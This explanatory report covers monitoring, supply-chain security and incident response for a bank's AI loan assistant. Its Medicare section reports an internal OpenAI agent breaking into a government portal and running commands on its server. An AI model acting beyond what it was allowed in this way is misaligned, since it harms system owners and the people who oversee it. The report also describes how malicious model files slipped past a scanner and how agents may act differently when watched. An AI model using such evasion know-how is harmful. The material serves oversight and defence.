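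*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version was 84% accurate at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers, and the June version was 51% accurate. An application that requested "gpt-4" without specifying a version switched from the March version to the June version when OpenAI changed which one the name referred to.

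A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed its parameters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. In one, starting on 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

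The other two faults began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into code. Separately, a change in how the system selected each next piece of text triggered a hidden bug in other software, and that bug sometimes excluded the most probable option.

Anthropic needed weeks to find and correct all three faults. Its regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. A customer would have had even less evidence, because the model's name and version had not changed.

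*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a check that outsiders can run. The tester sends the same prompts to an online service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across a range of alterations to the model. The researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced by the parameters Meta had published.

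A difference might come from compression or a harmless setting, so it does not prove that a service is worse or that its operator is cheating. The method also needs a reference copy, which is available only for open-weight models, though customers of a closed model could use answers they saved in an earlier month. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a lightly compressed copy or a different model handling only some requests.

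### Fixed versions and repeated tests

Many developers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one, a practice called version pinning. Pinning would have protected an application from the change in GPT-4, but not from Anthropic's faults, which affected the machines that ran the model.

The firm can look for such faults with a regression test, which asks the assistant the same questions at regular intervals. For example, the firm might ask 500 questions every week and normally get about 10 wrong answers, with an error equally likely on any question. It investigates whenever there are 17 or more wrong answers. If nothing has changed, chance will cause a false alarm in about one week out of 40. If the error rate doubles, the firm has nearly an 80% chance of noticing in the first week.

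Small or intermittent faults are harder to detect. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only about four of the 500 questions, and the assistant might still answer those four correctly. The firm should spread the questions over different days and hours, because a test on Monday morning won't detect a fault that occurs only when traffic is heavy. It should also compare individual answers with those from earlier weeks, since compression can change many answers while barely affecting the total score.

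India's draft asked lenders to define in advance what counts as a material change to a model, and to validate and approve the model again after any such change. It also asked for stricter controls on models that update automatically, including a clear limit on what the updates may change. A lender can follow these rules only if somebody tells it about a change or its own tests reveal one.

Pinning also ends when the developer retires the old version. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice. Reviewing a new version's answers to the loan assistant's 3,000 test questions, at two minutes per answer, would take 100 hours. A reviewer with ten hours a week to spare would need ten weeks, and the old version could be gone before she finished. The firm would have to start testing a replacement before it received notice, or pay for more reviewers.

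### Compromised files and libraries

An attacker can also tamper with a model, or the software around it, before it reaches the buyer. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands as well as numbers. Loading such a file runs the commands, so a malicious file can take over a computer before the model is used.

Hugging Face scans for dangerous pickle files, but attackers have found ways around the scanner. ReversingLabs, a security company, described two examples in *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025). The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and placed their commands before a broken section. The scanner failed on the broken files, but a computer that loaded one would run the commands before it reached the broken section. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this problem because they store only data, but they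 do not protect against a backdoor trained into the parameters.

Attackers can also get in through libraries, the ready-made software packages that programmers build on. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library that lets one program send requests to many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets. In one of the two versions, the code ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The attackers probably got publishing access through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software.

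The package repository removed both versions within hours. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components and so did not download the new ones.

If the loan assistant had used one of the malicious versions, the attackers could have stolen the firm's key to the developer's API and any password for the bank's document store. The assistant would still have answered questions about charges correctly, so no test of its answers would have revealed the theft.

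The firm can reduce this risk by pinning every library to a specific version and checking each file's digital fingerprint against the publisher's. It could also wait a few days before installing routine updates, which would have been long enough in LiteLLM's case. But waiting leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so the firm needs a faster process for urgent security fixes. A complete bill of materials would let the firm find out within minutes whether any of its products contained a compromised version.

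### Dependence on a few suppliers

A supplier can also withdraw a model that works well, and a buyer cannot predict this by testing the model. In June 2025, Windsurf, which makes a programming assistant, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models and had to look for capacity from other companies that hosted them. Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* that Windsurf had received less than a week's notice. TechCrunch had also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was planning to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, later said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

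Regulators worry about the same problem on a larger scale. Business Standard's *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (2026) reports that Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned that many financial institutions rely on the same few companies for cloud services, technology and AI models, so trouble at one company could affect many of them.

A buyer can easily overlook its dependence on a model's developer. A bank might buy a second assistant from another firm as a backup, only to learn during a breakdown that both firms use the same developer's model. Even a backup that uses a different developer's model may not be enough if 50 banks switch to it on the same morning and it can't serve them all.

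### Before the bank signs

The bank has the most influence before it signs a contract. It should ask the firm which developer's model and which version the assistant uses, and whether the developer can change the model without notice. It also needs to know where customers' questions go, who can read them, and how many earlier versions of the assistant failed the firm's tests. If the firm doesn't know whether the model can change without notice, the bank should assume that the developer can change it.

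The bank then runs its own tests, using questions from customers' letters and its current product sheets. It should keep some questions secret from the firm, so that the firm can't adjust the assistant to pass them. It could also run the assistant for a month without showing its answers to customers. Staff would answer as usual, and reviewers would compare the staff's replies with the assistant's. If 2,000 such comparisons found no mistakes by the assistant, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%, or 300 failures a month at full scale.

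### Contract terms

The bank might ask for these terms:

| Subject | What the firm would promise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice before anyone changes the model, instructions or search | Nobody gives notice of an accidental fault |
| Documentation and audit | Enough information to validate the assistant, and access to test records for the bank, its regulator or an outside expert | The firm cannot open the developer's systems to an auditor |
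| Incidents | A report within 24 hours of discovering a security breach or a pattern of wrong answers | The firm may not discover the problem |
| Data use | No training on customers' questions, and deletion after an agreed period | The bank cannot easily check this |
| Ending the contract | Six months of continued service, and a copy of the bank's records | The firm may go bankrupt |

The bank has no contract with the developer, so it depends on the firm, which can reliably promise only what the developer has promised it. If the developer gives the firm 60 days' notice of a new version and the firm spends 40 of them on its own checks before telling the bank, it cannot keep a promise to give the bank 30. The bank should ask to see the relevant parts of the firm's agreement with the developer. ASIFMA suggested that Singapore apply its rules on notice of change only to general-purpose AI providers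 with which an institution has a direct contract. Such a rule could miss the loan assistant, because the bank has no direct contract with the model's developer.

Small buyers may have to accept a large developer's standard terms. Regulation can strengthen their position, because a supplier that wants to sell to banks has to offer the terms banks legally need. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports banks' critical or important functions to include terms such as audit rights and exit arrangements. The loan assistant might not count as supporting such a function while it only gives advice.

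A supplier may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain costs, instead of information. Digital Policy Alert records that in March 2026 MAS published a handbook on AI risk, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook gives advice for cases where a vendor won't explain how it trained a model but offers to pay if the model infringes someone's intellectual property. Such a promise gives the vendor a reason to be careful and lets the buyer recover some losses. But it pays out only after something has gone wrong, so the bank would still need to test the assistant.

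### Permissions, fallback and exit

The bank can also limit the damage from faults that neither the tests nor the contract prevent. The assistant needs to read product sheets, so the bank can give it access to those and nothing else. A thief who stole the assistant's passwords would then get only documents that the bank already gives to customers. If the bank later wants the assistant to move repayment dates, it can grant that permission separately and withdraw it without shutting down the assistant.

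The bank also needs a way to switch the assistant off. ASIFMA warned that an immediate "kill switch" may not be feasible for some systems, and asked whether measures such as switching off one function would sometimes be enough. The loan assistant is easy to switch off because the bank can replace the chat window with a telephone number.

Answering the telephone would be harder. At five minutes each, the 200,000 monthly conversations would take almost 17,000 hours, or about 110 full-time employees. A page of standard answers, checked in advance by the loan department, might deal with 90% of the questions. The remaining 20,000 would take about 11 employees. The bank could already have some of these staff, since under the Reserve Bank of India's draft, customers should be able to switch from an AI model to a person on request.

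For a longer interruption, the bank needs a replacement. It should keep its own copies of the product sheets, the test questions with their correct answers, and the records of past conversations that it may lawfully retain. With these, it can test another firm's assistant in days because it doesn't have to write new questions. It could run the same questions on a possible replacement every few months, after checking that the replacement uses a different developer's model.

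The bank should also rehearse switching the assistant off. It could do this on a quiet Sunday morning and measure how many customers find the page of standard answers and how long the others wait on the telephone. If the wait reaches an hour, the bank needs more staff or a better page before it has to switch the assistant off on a busier day.

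## How is a model monitored in use?

Monitoring means measuring what an AI system does once people are using it. The bank has to notice that its assistant is failing before it can switch the assistant off. Tests before launch may miss failures because they cover only the questions testers thought of, and the bank's customers, its loans and the model behind the assistant can all change afterwards. Unlike checks during training, monitoring deals with answers that customers may already have acted on, so the damage grows the longer a failure goes unnoticed.

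### Six things to watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table applies them to the loan assistant:

| Category | Question | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers about charges in a weekly sample |
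| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Waiting times, outages, failed searches |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and do people understand it? | How many customers can correctly explain the answer they received |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Hidden commands in the documents it reads |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Conversations in which it advises someone whether to borrow |
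| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote "human flourishing"? | Whether its users fall into debt more often than similar customers |

The bank's servers can record every outage automatically, but the bank would have to follow two similar groups of customers for a year or more to learn whether the assistant leads people into debt.

Rao and colleagues based the categories on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from a NIST consortium. The publication gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The study usefully lists what specialists find difficult, but it doesn't show how common each difficulty is or which monitoring methods work.

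Many of the difficulties in monitoring a model come from a lack of agreed methods. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. A general tool is hard to build because the right measures depend on how the model is used. Even when a monitor detects something odd, an organisation may have no plan for what to do next.

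Trade secrets or privacy promises can also stop the developer, the hosting company and the deployer from sharing their records. Monitoring costs money, requires staff who understand AI, and competes with pressure to launch quickly. Compared with the papers, a larger share of the workshop comments concerned human factors and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have paid too little attention to how people use AI systems.

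### Drift

A model's predictions can get worse even if nobody changes the model, because the world around it changes. Specialists call this drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because different kinds of people start applying for loans. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes, so applicants with the same recorded details become more or less likely to repay than before.

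Suppose the bank also uses a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and the mix of applicants has changed since it built the model:

| Applicant's work | Share then | Share now | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Self-employed | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Temporary contract | 20% | 40% | 8% |

If the bank lends to all of them, its overall default rate rises from 3% to 4.4% because of data drift, although each group is as reliable as before. If each group's share had stayed the same but a recession had raised the default rate among temporary workers to 12%, the change would be concept drift.

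A bank can't monitor a credit model just by waiting to see who defaults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%. The lender has to wait 12 months to check whether about five of them defaulted. Even then, if the model were correct, eight or more customers would default about 13% of the time by chance.

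Banks therefore also compare today's applicants with those in the data behind the model. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If *e* is a group's expected share and *a* its actual share, then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

where Σ means adding up the results for all groups. In the example, workers with permanent jobs contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.10. Temporary workers contribute (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.14, and the self-employed contribute nothing. The index is therefore about 0.24. No group's contribution can be negative, so a rise in one group never cancels out a fall in another.

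The usual thresholds come from Lewis, who named the index in 1994. Below 0.10, the bank doesn't need to do anything. Between 0.10 and 0.25, it should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. On this scale, 0.24 falls just short of the top category, but *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from the statistical software company Minitab, treats 0.2 as a severe difference.

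Neither set of thresholds takes account of sample size. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use the traditional thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) measured this by simulating applicants in ten groups that were originally of equal size. When nothing had changed, the index still reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples of 50 people. When there was a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 people but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. A small lender could therefore rebuild its model in response to a shift that would not lead a large lender to do so.

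Potgieter and colleagues suggest that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any group, such as five percentage points, and then calculate a threshold that suits its sample size and number of groups. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the overlap between the two sets of shares, which is found by adding the smaller share for each group. Here the overlap is 30% + 30% + 20%, or 80%, which a manager may find easier to interpret than 0.24.

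These measures compare only inputs, so they miss concept drift. In the recession example, the index would be exactly zero. They can also flag changes that don't matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats several recent credit checks as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's record for marketing, every applicant looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. A high index is a reason to investigate, but the bank still has to compare predictions with actual defaults as they occur.

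### Why free text is harder

The bank can sort customers' questions to the loan assistant by topic and calculate the index across topics. This would reveal a surge in questions about fixed-rate loans. If customers start asking about a loan that didn't exist at launch, that topic's expected share is zero and the formula gives no finite result, but the bank would still want to know about the new topic.

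Checking whether the replies are right is much harder, because many different wordings can be correct. Evidence of a mistake may also arrive late or never. A customer wrongly told that repayment is free will discover the mistake when the bank charges her 150 euros, perhaps months later, while one wrongly told that she would have to pay a large penalty may keep her loan and never find out. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system works.

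Staff can't read 200,000 conversations a month, so the firm might have a second model grade the replies. The firm must also measure the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader flags 3% of replies as wrong. Staff check a sample and find that it flags 80% of wrong replies but also 2% of correct ones. The assistant's true error rate is then (3% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 1.3%.

Now suppose the grader's developer updates it, and it begins to reject 3% of correct replies. The share of replies marked wrong rises to about 4%, so the assistant seems to have become worse, although it hasn't changed. The firm should keep the grader on a fixed version where it can, and have staff check its grading again after any update.

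### Rare harm and many false alarms

Suppose 200 of the assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations (0.1%) are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 180 harmful conversations and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct. When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, which is known as the base-rate problem.

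The workload depends on what staff do with the flags. The second check in this table is another, slower model. It keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the false alarms. Staff spend two minutes on each conversation:

| What staff read | Conversations | Harmful ones found | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample, with no monitor | 2,000 | 2 | 67 |
| Everything the monitor flags | 2,178 | 180 | 73 |
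| A random sample of the flags | 500 | 41 | 17 |
| Flags that pass the second check | 362 | 162 | 12 |

The monitor is useful despite its false alarms, because staff find 90 times as many harmful conversations as they would by reading at random, for nearly the same work. The second check saves another 61 hours but raises the number of harmful conversations missed from 20 to 38. It would save much less time if it made the same mistakes as the monitor. If it kept 80% of the false alarms, staff would have to read about 1,760 conversations.

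Reading a sample of the flags works well for finding repeated faults. If an outdated product sheet causes most of the wrong answers, 41 examples are more than enough to find it. But a sample is unsuitable for emergencies, such as a customer in debt who mentions suicide. The bank should have staff quickly read every flag of that kind.

Measuring what the monitor misses is harder. The roughly 197,800 unflagged conversations contain only 20 harmful ones, so a random sample of 2,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. The firm can get a better estimate by giving the monitor 100 known harmful conversations and counting how many it flags, but this works only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

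### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

Organisations often rely on human oversight, in which a person reviews an AI system's output and can overrule it. Reviewers may trust the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

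In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it. The trial was small and used invented patients, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%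 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

People can also trust good advice too little. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen person had done well in an earlier task. One group received recommendations from an AI system that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, a second received them from a "fair" system that ignored both, and a third had no AI.

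The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that it could lead them to discriminate. They favoured women without AI but men with the discriminatory system. Yet even when a system rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Having a person decide therefore did not prevent discrimination, and some useful advice went unused.

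Better design can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with AI advice, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the AI's overall accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the uncertainty range was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

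Of every 12 flags the bank's reviewers check, 11 are false alarms, and after a morning of these a reviewer may dismiss a real one. The bank can measure how often this happens by adding conversations with known errors to the queue. If reviewers approve 15 out of 50, they are probably missing about 30% of the real errors too. The bank could also have reviewers read the relevant contract clause and write down the right answer before they see the assistant's.

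### What users report

Users notice problems that nobody thought to measure. After OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, they soon posted many examples on social media. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this informal reporting worked partly by luck, because the flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. A fault that affects a few people and is dull to read about would not spread in the same way.

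Dai and colleagues propose collecting such reports systematically. People who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences to an organisation, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider. The organisation combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and decides in advance what pattern will lead it to act. In one example, a charity collects reports from people who applied to a bank for loans. If financially healthy Black applicants report refusals unusually often, the charity can gather evidence for a discrimination case.

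A single complaint may be a misunderstanding, and staff who handle complaints one at a time can miss what they have in common. Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives 200 customers a month a wrong answer about charges, and 5% of them, or ten, complain. If those complaints are spread evenly across 40 branches, each branch receives one about every four months, and no branch manager has any reason to suspect the assistant. Someone who reads all ten together would probably see the connection within a month.

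Other fields have experience with both approaches. In the United States, a federal database forwards consumers' complaints to the financial companies concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing them as a whole. The US reporting system for vaccine side effects is used to detect those reported with unusual frequency. Its reports helped establish that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

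The main weakness of user reports is that the people who submit them are not a random sample. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. If customers who write in a second language are half as likely as others to report a wrong answer, equal complaint rates in the two groups would mean that they receive wrong answers twice as often. Nobody reports a mistake they haven't noticed, such as an imaginary penalty. Dai and colleagues treat reports as a supplement to other kinds of evaluation. For the bank, reports are better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common a known one is.

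### Agents that act over many steps

Suppose the bank lets the assistant move repayment dates. The assistant looks up the customer's account, reads the contract, calculates a new schedule, changes the date and sends a confirmation. A reviewer who reads only the confirmation, "Your payment is now due on the 15th," can't tell whether the assistant changed the right account.

The bank therefore needs to record every action as well as the conversation. For each step, the record should include the time, the tool the agent used, what it sent and received, the model version and who approved the step. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete this record. Rao and colleagues found that such records are hard to assemble when parts of a system run on different computers, because each part may keep its own log.

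Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, about 18% of 20-step tasks will contain a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. By the same arithmetic, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step will wrongly flag about 18% of flawless 20-step tasks. Checking steps one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination, such as reading a customer's balance and then opening an attacker's web address. The monitor should therefore examine the whole sequence, although this takes more computation. An agent may also behave differently when it detects monitoring.

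It is better to prevent dangerous actions than to detect them afterwards. A bank, for example, can restrict its agent to the logged-in customer's account and to one change of date per month. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, handles many actions with lists of permitted commands and isolated environments, so an automatic reviewer judges only a small share. In testing, Cursor gave this reviewer the same case several times. When its decisions were split, such as six to allow and four to block, its instructions were usually too vague.

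A person can approve an agent's irreversible steps. How much work this creates depends on how common such steps are. In an Anthropic study, as reported by the software company Cosmic, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, so irreversible actions may be more common in a bank.

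If a bank's AI assistant handles 5,000 requests a month in 20 steps each, it takes 100,000 actions. Approving every one would take nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each. If 0.8% are irreversible, approving only those would take about 13 hours, and the reviewer would have more reason to pay attention. But somebody has to classify correctly which actions are irreversible. The bank can't recall an email, but it can reverse a change to a payment date the next morning, unless the customer has already spent the money she thought she didn't owe yet.

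### Logs and privacy

Good monitoring depends on detailed records, which may reveal a customer's debts, illness or divorce. Even with the name removed, the times and details of a customer's actions may be enough to identify them. Privacy rules can also slow an investigation, as they did in 2025 by limiting Anthropic engineers' access to conversations that users had complained about.

One compromise is to study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic's Clio system sorts chats into clusters and has a model describe each cluster, so staff can see that many people ask about a subject without reading what each person wrote. The bank could use such a system to spot a surge in questions about repayment charges. The bank would still have to read individual conversations to find out whether the answers were wrong. Rao and colleagues also note that Clio can't definitively establish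 what users intended.

The bank can also keep different records for different lengths of time. It might delete ordinary conversations after 90 days, keep flagged ones until staff have dealt with them, and let only a few trained reviewers read either. But if the customer asks about early repayment in April and repays in October, the bank will have deleted the conversation by the time she complains.

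To prepare for such cases, the bank could let customers download their conversations, each with a reference number. The bank would keep only the versions of the model, instructions and product sheets that the assistant used, filed under the same number. In October, the customer could bring her copy, and the firm's engineers could ask the question again with the sheets from April.

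## Who must act, and who pays, when a model causes harm?

If the firm's engineers reproduce the wrong answer in October, the bank has an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Other customers may have lost money too, because the assistant could have given the same answer since April. The bank has to stop the assistant from giving that answer, find the people who relied on it and settle who will repay them.

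### Responding to an incident

The response has six steps: detect the incident, contain it, preserve the evidence, notify people, find the cause, and decide whether to put the system back into use.

Automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The bank therefore needs one contact whom branch staff, customers and the firm can reach, and who has the authority to act on their reports.

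To contain the mistake, the bank can restrict the assistant by passing every question about early repayment to staff, have the firm restore an earlier version (a rollback), or switch the assistant off. Restriction keeps the service running, but it works only if the bank knows which questions the assistant gets wrong. A rollback would not help if the cause is an outdated product sheet, because the earlier version would read the same sheet.

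Containment can destroy evidence, since a restart may erase temporary records and a corrected sheet may overwrite the faulty one. At 30,000 euros a month, the mistake about charges costs customers about 42 euros an hour, so the bank can reasonably take an hour to copy conversations, documents and version numbers first. If the assistant were sending account details to strangers, the bank should switch it off at once, even if it may lose some records.

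The bank then has to notify the customers. Suppose the mistake lasted six months and affected 1,200 people. If the bank deletes ordinary conversations after 90 days, it can identify only about half of those people from its records. It could write to everyone who has paid an early repayment charge since April and ask whether the assistant misled them. The firm should also warn any other banks that use its assistant, since their versions may have the same fault.

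Investigators may find the cause by replaying the conversation with one part changed at a time. They have more to examine when the model is an agent, and Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework that separates faults in the system (such as in its training), circumstances (such as the tools it could use) and errors (such as misreading a request).

Before the assistant returns to full use, the bank could let it handle 5% of conversations for a week, or about 2,300, and have staff check them all. The checks would take about 77 hours at two minutes each. If the assistant still made the mistake once in a thousand conversations, there would be about a 10% chance that the mistake wouldn't appear in any of the conversations staff checked.

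The bank can't complete most of these steps alone:

| Step | What the bank can do | What it needs from the firm | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read complaints and sampled conversations | Records of searches and errors | See whether other customers of the model have the same problem |
| Contain | Switch the assistant off | Restore earlier instructions | Restore or withdraw a version of the model |
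| Preserve evidence | Save complaints and product sheets | Save instructions and the replies from the API | Save the parameters and server records |
| Notify | Tell customers and its regulator | Tell other banks | Tell everyone else who builds on the model |
| Find the cause | Find an outdated sheet | Find a bad instruction | Find a fault in training or in its servers |
| Return to use | Make the decision | Repeat the tests | Confirm that it has corrected the model |

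The last column would be different for an open-weight model. The bank would hold its own copy and could restore an old version itself, but it might have nobody to ask about a fault in training.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed.

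The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, without an account or password, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

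| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
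| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Most of the delay was in detecting the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia had not noticed it at all. OpenAI also took a week to learn of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody contained the breach because nobody knew about it. Switching off the agent would not have been enough, since others could still have found the flaw in the portal. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, 87 days after the agent used the flaw. OpenAI had, however, kept enough records to reconstruct the agent's actions two months later, and it offered to share supporting evidence.

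Both sides handled the notification badly. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the breach after recording it. It then sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. A telephone call to the agency's head of security would probably have prevented that delay.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also faults the government, whose procedures for malicious hacking were good but not designed for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

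OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

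The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. The offence's scope would depend on what courts considered reasonable, for example whether a developer must watch its agents as they work or may check the records weeks later.

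### Who has to report, and how fast

Several laws already require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
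| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", with deadlines from 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of "frontier" models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours |

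Whether a developer has to report depends largely on how much computation it used to train its model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶. Neither the bank nor the software firm trains models that come close to either threshold.

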